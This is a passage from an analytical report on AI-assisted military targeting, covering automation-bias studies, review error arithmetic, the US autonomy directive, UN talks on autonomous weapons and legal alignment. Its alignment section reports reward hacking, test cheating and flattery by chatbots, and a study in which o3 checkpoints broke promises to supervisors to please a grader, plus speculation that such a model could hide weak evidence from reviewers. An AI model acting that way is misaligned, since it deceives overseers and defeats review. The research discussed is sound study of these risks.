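The trust that senior American officers express in military AI also depends on how it is used. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical military uses of AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower for uses with the most civilian deaths than for those with the fewest. It was 0.09 lower for full autonomy than for a system that shared control with a person. The survey measured only stated trust, and officers who say they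 distrust AI may still accept its recommendations, for example at the end of a long shift.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly. But people do not always notice what has influenced them. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's advice changed participants' views on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. A language model's unexplained recommendation might also sway a staff officer, though that experiment did not involve targeting.

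### Why the results conflict

The results probably differ because people rely on advice more when they cannot check it. The Australian officers could watch the stranger, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. In the nine-country experiment, people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of the algorithm's opinions, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. An officer who has only a name, a score and 20 seconds, as some reportedly did with Lavender, is more like Holbrook's participants than the Australian officers. The studies also differed in their participants, warnings and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

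Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In their experiment, however, the description did not reflect accuracy, because the "well-tested" adviser was wrong just as often. Teaching officers to heed test results is useful only if those results apply to the software and conditions they face.

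Explanations have had mixed effects. More detailed information eliminated the Israeli participants' preference for human sources, and explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations, according to the abstract. But being more willing to approve the software's proposals is an improvement only if the additional strikes are lawful. A research review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

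The evidence on time pressure is weaker. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined shorter time limits with more hidden features, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Holbrook's participants could study the final image as long as they liked and still deferred, which suggests haste is not the only cause.

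### What review achieves

Suppose software nominates N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones. The number of wrong nominations that reviewers approve is then

N × e × (1 − c).

The table applies this formula to invented cases.

| Nominations | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | Half | 50 |
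| 1,000 | 100 | A tenth | 90 |
| 3,000 | 300 | Half | 150 |
| 3,000 | 300 | A tenth | 270 |
| 1,000, from more accurate software | 50 | A tenth | 45 |

With 1,000 nominations, the better reviewers halve the errors to 50, while the weaker ones barely reduce them. If faster work triples the nominations, the better reviewers approve 150 wrong ones, more than the weaker reviewers did before. To keep the errors at 50, they would have to catch five in every six. They would probably catch a smaller share than before, because the same staff would have a third of the time for each case.

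The last row shows how reviewers can cancel out most of an improvement in the software. The new software makes half as many errors, but if reviewers come to trust it and catch only a tenth of its errors, 45 wrong nominations get through instead of 50. This is a realistic concern, because a systematic review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

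A high rejection rate does not prove that review works. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominated targets are wrong. A reviewer who rejected every tenth nomination without looking would reject about ten of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, so about 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. To judge a review process, investigators need to know which nominations the staff rejected and whether they were right to do so.

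Nominating more targets can also lead to more civilian deaths, even when every target is lawful. Armies have often held back from lawful attacks, partly because they could not find or strike every target. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. He argues, on theoretical rather than experimental grounds, that the extra capacity erodes restraint.

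### Testing the proposed remedies

One proposal is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Evidence from cancer screening offers some support. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared software that marked suspicious areas automatically with software that people used for confirmation. People missed fewer cancers when they used the software for confirmation, and they raised no more false alarms.

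Participants in both the aircraft and missile experiments gave their own answer first, but in the missile experiments most of them abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Recording a first judgement may be more useful if a disagreement automatically sends the case to someone else. The records would also let supervisors count how often staff change their answer to match the machine's.

Forced delays are meant to make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which prompting people to deliberate reduced overtrust. They suggest trying this in decisions about force, for instance by requiring a period of thought before the advice appears. However, their own participants had no time limit when they first identified the target, so extra time may do little unless reviewers can use it to examine more evidence. For example, a reviewer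 given ten more minutes could spot a playground in a recent satellite image, but would learn nothing new from a risk score alone.

A military could test reviewers directly by planting nominations it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch, provided that it removes the rest before anyone can act on them. The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 50 of 100, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%, but if they catch five of ten, it could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real mistakes, or staff would learn to recognise them. Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, given the finding that people make more errors with consistently accurate automation.

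A second reviewer could help if the two work independently. Suppose the first reviewer lets 50 wrong nominations through. If the second catches half of them, 25 remain. But if the second sees the same screen with the first reviewer's approval on it, and catches only a tenth, 45 remain. The second reviewer should therefore have different information, or at least not know the first reviewer's decision.

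Showing the age of data would address one of the failures in Minab. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* describes a way to study such displays. Participants search a drone image for a target and choose between a cue from an automated assistant and one from a human commander. The commander is always right but takes five seconds longer. The screen can show the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors behind it, or both. Researchers can then test whether people choose the slower source when the data is old. In a targeting office, the display would have to show when someone last observed the site, because a clerk could correct a spelling mistake in a ten-year-old record and make it look new.

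### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

Laboratory error rates do not transfer directly to a military headquarters. The advice in the aircraft and missile experiments was wrong about half the time. If real software is wrong much less often, staff may become less watchful than the participants were. But trained analysts may know far more about their targets than members of the public know about wing shapes.

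The aircraft experiments also tested only errors of commission, not errors of omission like those staff may have made in Minab. The cancer-screening research is relevant because people relied too much on the software's marks, but medical images are very different from target files.

Real staffs also work long shifts. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* simulated undersea threat detection and found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. Automatic cues did not improve their detection of threats, even when they were alert. A short online test with rested volunteers would not reveal either problem.

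Orders can matter more than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures may require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. They believe Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training individual officers to be more sceptical would not have been enough.

War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow the options before a commander realises there was a choice to make. Suppose a system displays ten of 200 possible targets. Reviewers might reject every mistake among those ten, yet never learn that one of the other 190 would have offered the same military advantage with less danger to civilians. An experiment in which participants see one target and answer yes or no cannot measure that effect.

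## Rules on human judgement: the US directive and the UN talks

Experiments have not settled how much human checking a targeting system needs, but some armed forces already have rules that require it. The best-known is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. States have also discussed rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. The directive and the UN talks both focus on weapons that choose their own targets, so they barely cover software that recommends a target for a person to approve.

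### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main policy in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current version, is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "target selection" and "failure" but not "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association also noted the lack of a definition. According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the phrase has been central to the American position at the UN, so changing it would have been very significant.

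Flexible wording is useful because a crew with one minute to stop a missile cannot exercise the same kind of judgement as a staff with a week to study a building. But the flexibility also lets the Pentagon decide that very little judgement is appropriate.

The directive's other requirements depend on whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select targets itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone that hunts for any tank in a set area, as some drones in Ukraine can, would therefore be autonomous, even though a person chose the type of target and the area.

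Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces receive them. The officials check that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask the operator if it can't. They also check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before forces receive the weapon, the officials also require realistic tests that allow for enemy countermeasures, and a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

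Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriot's errors in 2003 are among the best documented of any automated weapon. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

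### Why targeting software largely escapes it

The directive applies only to weapon systems. The Maven Smart System does not fire anything, so the Pentagon can treat it as outside the rules. Even if Maven and the aircraft that drops the bomb were counted as one weapon system, that system would not need senior review. The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software identifies potential targets and cues them to an operator who keeps control over which ones to engage. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and legal review, but not the three officials' approval.

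Some of the directive's requirements would suit targeting software. Operators must get "transparent feedback on system status", and relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. If applied to Maven, these requirements could have required a notice that the software had not checked the age of the Minab record.

Congress has considered closing this gap. Brian Hudson reports in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. Hudson wants Congress to go further and adopt a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the rule would suspend the software in comparable missions until independent reviewers had examined the data and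 the approval process. The Pentagon would also have to explain the software's role publicly.

A stop rule would give commanders a strong reason to prevent errors, and it would not depend on their willingness to investigate themselves. It could also force a staff back to manual methods during a war, and nobody has shown that manual methods are safer. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions would reduce that risk, but someone would still have to decide which missions are comparable.

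### The revision ordered in 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made faster adoption a priority but did not amend the directive. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), one of the memorandum's aims is to eliminate barriers to rapid deployment.

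The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, a provision widely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

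Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon that month how it would balance rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries might manipulate autonomous weapons into killing civilians or friendly troops. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to undermine American access to allies' bases and airspace (Gallego, 2026). The government had not published a new directive by late September, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua's report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026).

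### The UN draft on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). States could therefore work on the content without first agreeing whether it would bind them.

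The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group's working draft that December, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Software like Lavender or Maven does not fit this description if a person approves each attack.

The draft followed a two-tier approach, in which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) discusses the version of July 2026. That version prohibited the use of weapons whose effects the attacker could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For other autonomous weapons, it required human judgement and control, and listed four measures for putting this into practice. It also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and weapons that are predictable, reliable,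 traceable and explainable.

The ICRC considered this a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC could hardly imagine a realistic battle in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The other would limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus can carry troops one day and only civilians the next. Earlier drafts had contained this limit, which would rule out autonomous weapons that search for propane tanks, as a Russian drone reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia.

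The experts agreed on a final text in early September, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Three weeks later The Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had weakened it on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises the Post's article, they forced the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's summary adds that they also removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for considering ethics. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post's account relies on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it reviewed, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026).

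States also disagree about the wording that remained. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

### The November review conference

At the CCW's review conference in November, most participating governments wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* lists 98 states that supported one or were open to it. The CCW decides by consensus, so this support was not enough to start negotiations.

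Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the UN talks. Supporters of a binding protocol had begun the week proposing to negotiate one by 2028, but they gave up the word "protocol" and accepted "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" instead. At about 2 a.m. the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

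The experts will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) sets out most of the positions below.

| State or organisation | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Holds that existing IHL already covers these weapons |
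| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the push for a binding protocol |
| Turkey | Opposes using the experts' work as the basis for a binding instrument |
| Switzerland, which presided | Called the compromise a "significant step forward" |
| ICRC | Regrets the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules |

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look outside the CCW. States went outside it in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but neither the United States nor Russia joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind two of the countries developing them.

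### Separate talks on decision support

Governments discussed decision-support software in a different UN forum, the informal exchanges on military AI held in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. In a briefing for the meeting, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had put safeguards in place. These would include limits to keep the systems' speed and scale within their users' cognitive capacities. States would also have to ensure that life-and-death decisions were not effectively automated, with humans only nominally making them.

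Human Rights Watch argues that a decision-maker needs training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. Staff may be unable to question an output because the model is too opaque, because its data or design is secret, or because nobody documented how its parts interact. More training would not solve the last two problems.

On 16 September, witnesses raised a similar concern with the US Congress, saying that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that involve AI, as Oliverio reported.

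### Four standards and one approval record

The following record is invented. It describes a planned strike on a building, which a major approved on behalf of a colonel.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Target | Warehouse, listed as an ammunition store |
| Reason displayed | Score of 0.91 and two vehicle sightings |
| Newest image opened | 14 months old |
| Expected civilian casualties | 3, with a cut-off of 5 |
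| Time spent on the case | 40 seconds |
| Major's cases that hour | 60, with no refusals |
| Responsible commander | The colonel |

The record satisfies a rule that a person must approve each strike, but it would do so even if the major had approved the strike without reading anything.

A rule that the person must understand the basis for the strike is harder to apply. The score of 0.91 means little unless the major knew how often such scores had been right in similar conditions, and a log can't show what someone understood. The rule could require the major to write a short explanation, but a language model could draft it.

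The record probably fails a rule requiring that the person have enough time and information to refuse. The major could read the summary in 40 seconds but could hardly find and study a newer image. The absence of refusals proves little by itself, because all 60 targets may have been sound. Another team may have spent days checking them, so an inspector would need that team's records too. The inspector should also ask what happens to officers who refuse.

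The record satisfies a rule that a commander answers for the result, because it identifies the colonel. But the rule takes effect only if someone investigates, and nine months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had not published its findings. A colonel who expects an investigation has a reason to give the major more time. But a colonel who could not have known about a software fault may be punished for it while the fault remains.

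Requiring that reviewers have enough time and information to refuse a strike would do the most to prevent mistaken ones, and inspectors can measure much of this. But at ten minutes each, the major's 60 cases would take ten hours instead of 40 minutes. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not specify which of these standards applies.

### Legal review of software that keeps changing

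Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare, which plainly include a drone that selects its own targets. Software that only recommends targets is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, but an army that relies on it to decide whom to attack has arguably adopted a new method of warfare. A state that reads the article narrowly could still field the software without a review. The US directive requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies a weapon system, so it covers the software only if the software counts as part of such a system.

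Software updates create a second problem. The army corps that tested Maven worked in 90-day cycles, so a legal review that took six months would finish about two versions late. The directive requires new tests after software changes, but new senior approval only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved.

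Small changes can add up without any one of them seeming substantial. Suppose that a system wrongly flags 1% of civilians and that each of ten updates raises this rate by a tenth. The final rate is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%.

Reviewers would notice the increase if they compared each update with the version they had approved rather than the previous update. They could also set an error rate above which the approval lapses.

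Unchanged software can also perform worse when the weather or the enemy's habits change. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. Hudson notes that the ICRC has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality. A one-time review before purchase cannot detect later declines in performance, so an army would need to keep measuring errors for as long as it used the software.

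### The military case against stricter rules

Opponents of stricter rules argue that people are sometimes too slow. This is convincing for missile defence, for which the directive already makes an exception, but it does not justify a 40-second review of a warehouse, because a warehouse does not move. A treaty could set different minimum standards for incoming missiles, moving vehicles and fixed buildings, instead of requiring only "appropriate" human judgement for all three.

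Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever technology an army uses, but they do not specify what a reviewer must see or how an army must test its software. Russia argues that existing law is enough. A new treaty might restate the rules less clearly, but most governments at the November conference held that states had not designed existing law for automated targeting decisions.

Better data and faster analysis may also make attacks more precise. If so, a moratorium could lead to more civilian deaths. Hudson accepts that this is possible in principle, but says precision depends on the age and quality of the data and on whether people have time to challenge the result. Armies that expect the software to save lives could publish its error rates as evidence.

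The hardest objection to answer is that rivals might not follow the rules. A treaty binding every major power would reduce this worry, but the United States and Russia have both resisted one. Even if they agreed, inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, because the same drone can often attack with or without an operator, and an army can change its settings after the inspectors leave. Records of who approved each attack, and what information they saw, would be better evidence than the drone itself, but few armies would willingly show them to an enemy.

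## Comparison with value alignment in civilian AI

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend and value rather than a flawed stand-in. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) divides it into a normative problem, specifying how a system should act, and a technical problem, getting the system to comply. Targeting software raises both, because someone has to decide what counts as a lawful target or excessive harm, and engineers then have to build a program that follows that decision.

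### Four alignment problems in civilian systems

A system that relies on a flawed proxy can appear to work. Researchers found that a program for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the image. If one hospital treats many more pneumonia patients than another, such a program can score well without detecting any disease.

Even a good proxy measure can become unreliable once people or training methods optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, passing a set of tests is a reasonable sign that a program works, but an AI model rewarded for passing them can learn to cheat. Similarly, chatbots trained on people's approval can learn to flatter them.

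A system may also fail on unfamiliar data. In one video game experiment, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the right. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

Finally, oversight may not keep up with the system. People cannot read everything a language model produces, so developers often train it with a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. A model that aims for high scores and a model that does what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the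 task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In a separate test, a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests was more than twice as sensitive to the grader's preferences as the original.

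These were not finished products, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. But the results suggest that a model can do well on a safety test because it has learned what testers reward, in which case its score is little evidence of how it will behave when nobody is grading it.

### Four stand-ins used in targeting

The table compares four legal concepts with the quantities that have stood in for them.

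| Legal concept | Stand-in | Civilian counterpart | How close the likeness is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful target | Membership score | X-ray program that detects the hospital | Exact |
| "Excessive" harm | Casualty cut-off value | Test score used as a pass mark | Exact only where officers treat a "low" estimate as proof of legality |
| Military advantage | Number of strikes | Time spent on an app, taken as benefit to the user | Exact, but people respond to the measure, not the software |
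| Human judgement | Approval clicks | Raters' approval of a chatbot's answers | Exact for overloaded reviewers, only verbal for models that adapt to a grader |

Lavender reportedly scored people partly on signals such as frequent changes of address, which correlate with membership of an armed group much as the hospital where an X-ray was taken correlates with pneumonia. The evacuation of northern Gaza resembles moving the coin in the game, because a new address increasingly identified people who had fled. Unless developers adjusted the scores, Lavender would have kept ranking people without any obvious malfunction. Maven's poor results in the Philippines were a different kind of failure, because the software got worse at recognising objects, whereas the game agent remained skilful but went to the wrong place.

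A doctor can check for pneumonia with other tests, but no test can establish that someone is a lawful target, because that is partly a legal question. Even a score that perfectly predicted membership in Hamas's military wing would not settle whether it is lawful to attack a cook who belongs to it.

The cut-off value is a weaker match. Formally, it determines who approves a strike, so it stands in for "excessive" only when officers treat it as a legal test. But any cut-off is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, even if everyone is honest. Suppose planners propose 100 strikes that would each cause six civilian casualties. They estimate four casualties for half the strikes and eight for the other half, so their estimates are right on average. With a cut-off of five, 50 strikes pass without higher approval. Planners expect these to cause 200 casualties, but they cause 300, because the cut-off selected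 the strikes with low estimates.

The error grows if planners adjust their assumptions until the casualty estimate falls below the cut-off. Choosing a smaller bomb reduces both the estimate and the harm, but an optimistic guess about how many residents have left reduces only the estimate. A military could detect the problem by comparing the estimates for strikes just below the cut-off with the casualties that investigations later found.

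Counting strikes to measure military success follows Goodhart's law more closely. Klare reports that command-and-control targets made up more than 2,000 of the 13,000 targets the White House counted in Iran. Such a total can keep rising after forces have hit the most valuable targets, but international humanitarian law requires each attack to offer a definite advantage of its own. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, or about 52 an hour. There is no public evidence that anyone trained targeting software to maximise the number of strikes. The problem is older than AI, since commanders and officials respond to the count as they did to body counts in Vietnam.

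An approval click is a proxy for judgement. Reviewers with seconds per case face much the same problem as people trying to check everything a chatbot produces. *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (Villar, 2026) warns that requiring a person to authorise an attack may not be a sufficient safeguard. Woodcock and Dorsey describe operators who increasingly approve a system's outputs instead of examining the intelligence behind them. They defend "friction" in the process because it gives people room to doubt and verify.

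For most targeting tools, the resemblance to Højmark's experiment is only in the terms used to describe them. An image classifier gives a truck the same score whether or not an officer is watching. The resemblance could become substantive if developers used analysts' approval clicks as training data. An analyst who accepted every detection would then be labeling the false ones as correct.

Language models are a more direct concern, because developers train them with the kind of grading that Højmark and colleagues studied. According to reports cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, Maven now includes xAI's language model Grok, which generated 2,000 of the first 5,000 targets in Iran. A model that had learned to satisfy graders might draft a target file that passes review instead of one that points out weak evidence. A military could test for this by adapting Højmark's method. It would teach one copy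 of the model that reviewers reward speed and another that they reward caution, then count how often each copy mentions a known flaw in a file.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Armies have an agreed legal text, whereas civilian AI developers mostly write their own principles, often with little public input. Kolt and colleagues point out that Anthropic's original principles for Claude included conflicting values, with limited guidance on how to reconcile them. A soldier who wants to know whether a functioning hospital is protected can consult a treaty, a manual and a legal adviser, and commanders and courts can punish violations. The law gives much less guidance on when civilian harm is "excessive", which it leaves to a commander's judgement, and courts examine very few strikes.

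Most targeting tools also have no goals of their own. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on that representation, and a table of population densities does neither. Calling such a tool "misaligned" can only mean that its figures are wrong or that people use it for something it cannot do. Ordinary testing and data maintenance would help a great deal here, and civilian research on hidden goals adds little.

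Some of the gravest choices were human orders that staff and software carried out as given. Even software that estimated civilian deaths perfectly would have allowed strikes up to Israel's reported ceiling of 20 civilian deaths each. At that limit, 100 strikes would kill 2,000 civilians, compared with 500 under a ceiling of five. Aligning the software more closely with its operator would not have prevented any of those deaths and might have made the order easier to carry out.

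Developers of civilian AI also get a steadier supply of feedback than developers of targeting systems. Users of a civilian product can complain, switch to a competitor or sue, and developers can compare two versions on thousands of people within days, although this feedback can mislead them, as happened with the flattering chatbots. After an air strike, the people best placed to report a mistake may be dead, and armies often do not investigate.

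Missing feedback can make a targeting system look more accurate than it is. Suppose strikes kill 900 fighters and 100 civilians whom software wrongly identified as fighters. If staff record everyone killed as a fighter unless an investigation finds otherwise, and investigators identify only five of the civilians, the recorded accuracy will be 99.5% instead of 90%. Developers who retrained the software on those records would treat 95 of its mistakes as correct examples.

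Errors can also go uncorrected before a strike. Woodcock and Dorsey describe a documentary in which a former Defense Intelligence Agency target analyst says staff were supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. The analyst says records went unreviewed for years and staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Managers reportedly knew this and considered it acceptable. This is one person's testimony, but it is consistent with the old entry for the Minab school.

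### The law as an alignment target

Some researchers want AI systems to follow the law whatever their users want. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing AI agents, systems that can do computer-based work as well as human experts, to obey human laws. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system motivated to obey the law even if the person it works for doesn't want it to. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before entrusting AI agents with government power, officials must verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

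In principle, a law-following agent would address the problem of AI systems faithfully executing unlawful orders. It would refuse to nominate a tower block as a target solely to frighten residents, even if the order came from the top of the chain of command.

Kolt and colleagues give several reasons for using the law. In democracies, legislators make it through public procedures, courts refine it in real disputes, and legal reasoning offers methods for resolving conflicts between rules. They also suggest that laws written for people could slow AI enough for humans to monitor it. In targeting, the duty to verify could have this effect if software could not forward a nomination until someone had examined a recent image. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum, so a system that complies may still behave badly.

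The strongest objection is that someone must choose which version of the law the system follows. Kolt and colleagues list the decisions involved, including the jurisdiction, the areas of law, the method of interpretation and the required level of assurance. For a targeting agent, designers would have to decide whether to apply Additional Protocol I or only customary law. They would also have to decide whether to treat the cook in the military wing as a lawful target, as Israel's position implies, or as a civilian, as the ICRC's guidance does. An army would presumably choose its own government's interpretation, so in disputed cases aligning the system with the law would again mean aligning it with the operator.

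Advocates can reply that a system does not have to resolve every dispute to refuse clearly illegal orders. That is a good answer, but the system would need accurate facts, and the database entry for the Minab school did not contain them.

A second objection concerns the law itself. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) warns that people can distort the proportionality rule so that it no longer serves a humanitarian purpose. Kolt and colleagues also note that lawmakers wrote most laws with human limits in mind. The proportionality rule, for example, does not cap the number of attacks, so software that always obeyed it could help an army kill many more civilians in total. Legal alignment could still prevent some unlawful deaths, but governments would need other policies to limit total civilian deaths.

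The proposal is also narrower than its name suggests. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* describes it as a set of propositions about agents that plan and pursue complex goals. That could include a future language-model agent in Maven, but not Lavender's scores or the casualty formula. Even for agents, the idea is contested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical constraints and the legal basis for giving software duties without making it a legal person. In war, a duty on the software would be a poor substitute for a duty on the commander, because software cannot be court-martialed.

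### Whether software hardens the law

Vestner (2024), a reserve legal adviser to the Swiss Armed Forces, argues in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that AI might change what the law means without changing the treaty's wording. In Vestner's view, software needs precise settings, so armies will have to put numbers on terms that states left vague. A standard of statistical certainty will then probably replace the "reasonable military commander". Commanders who get used to these numbers may apply them even when they are not using AI, and allies who share procedures may adopt common thresholds.

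As an example, Vestner suggests that an army might define the absence of doubt as 80% certainty that an object is contributing to military action or that a person is not a civilian. The threshold could vary with the situation but could not be below 50%. If an army attacked 1,000 people who each had an 80% chance of being lawful targets, about 200 of them would probably be civilians. At 51%, about 490 would be. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume civilian status "in case of doubt", and many lawyers would find doubt in both cases.

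Vestner's example for precautions shows how a probability threshold can leave out the number of people a precaution could save. An army might treat a precaution as not feasible if it had less than a 20% chance of preventing civilian harm and conflicted sharply with military needs. Suppose one check has a 15% chance of saving 40 people, and another has a 30% chance of saving one. The first would save six lives on average and the second 0.3, but only the first falls below the 20% threshold.

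For proportionality, Vestner describes a computational model by Zurek and colleagues that assigns weights and probabilities to civilian harm and to military gains such as captured ground, disruption of the enemy and the safety of the attacker's own troops. The legal researcher Taylor Woodcock, however, concludes that AI decision support systems cannot currently make the contextual, value-based judgements that proportionality requires, according to the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023).

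Vestner replies to such concerns that using numbers does not in itself make targeting less humane, because people can still build the protection of human dignity into the process. Precise settings could also make the law clearer, because states would have to explain how they apply it. This is an advantage over an officer's unexplained instinct, since critics can challenge an 80% threshold and investigators can check whether staff followed it.

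But states would have to publish their thresholds, and they usually keep them secret. A classified number may guide an army's own staff, but it does not clarify the law for anyone else. Vestner acknowledges that states may avoid agreeing on numbers to preserve their freedom of action.

The thresholds also change more easily than "hardening" suggests. American casualty cut-offs varied between campaigns, Israel reportedly raised its ceiling within hours of the October 2023 attack, and officers lowered the score Lavender required when they ran short of targets. Software fixes a standard for the person reviewing a case, but lets a senior officer change it for thousands of cases at once. A legal standard that depends on many officers' judgement is applied less consistently, but is harder to loosen with one order.

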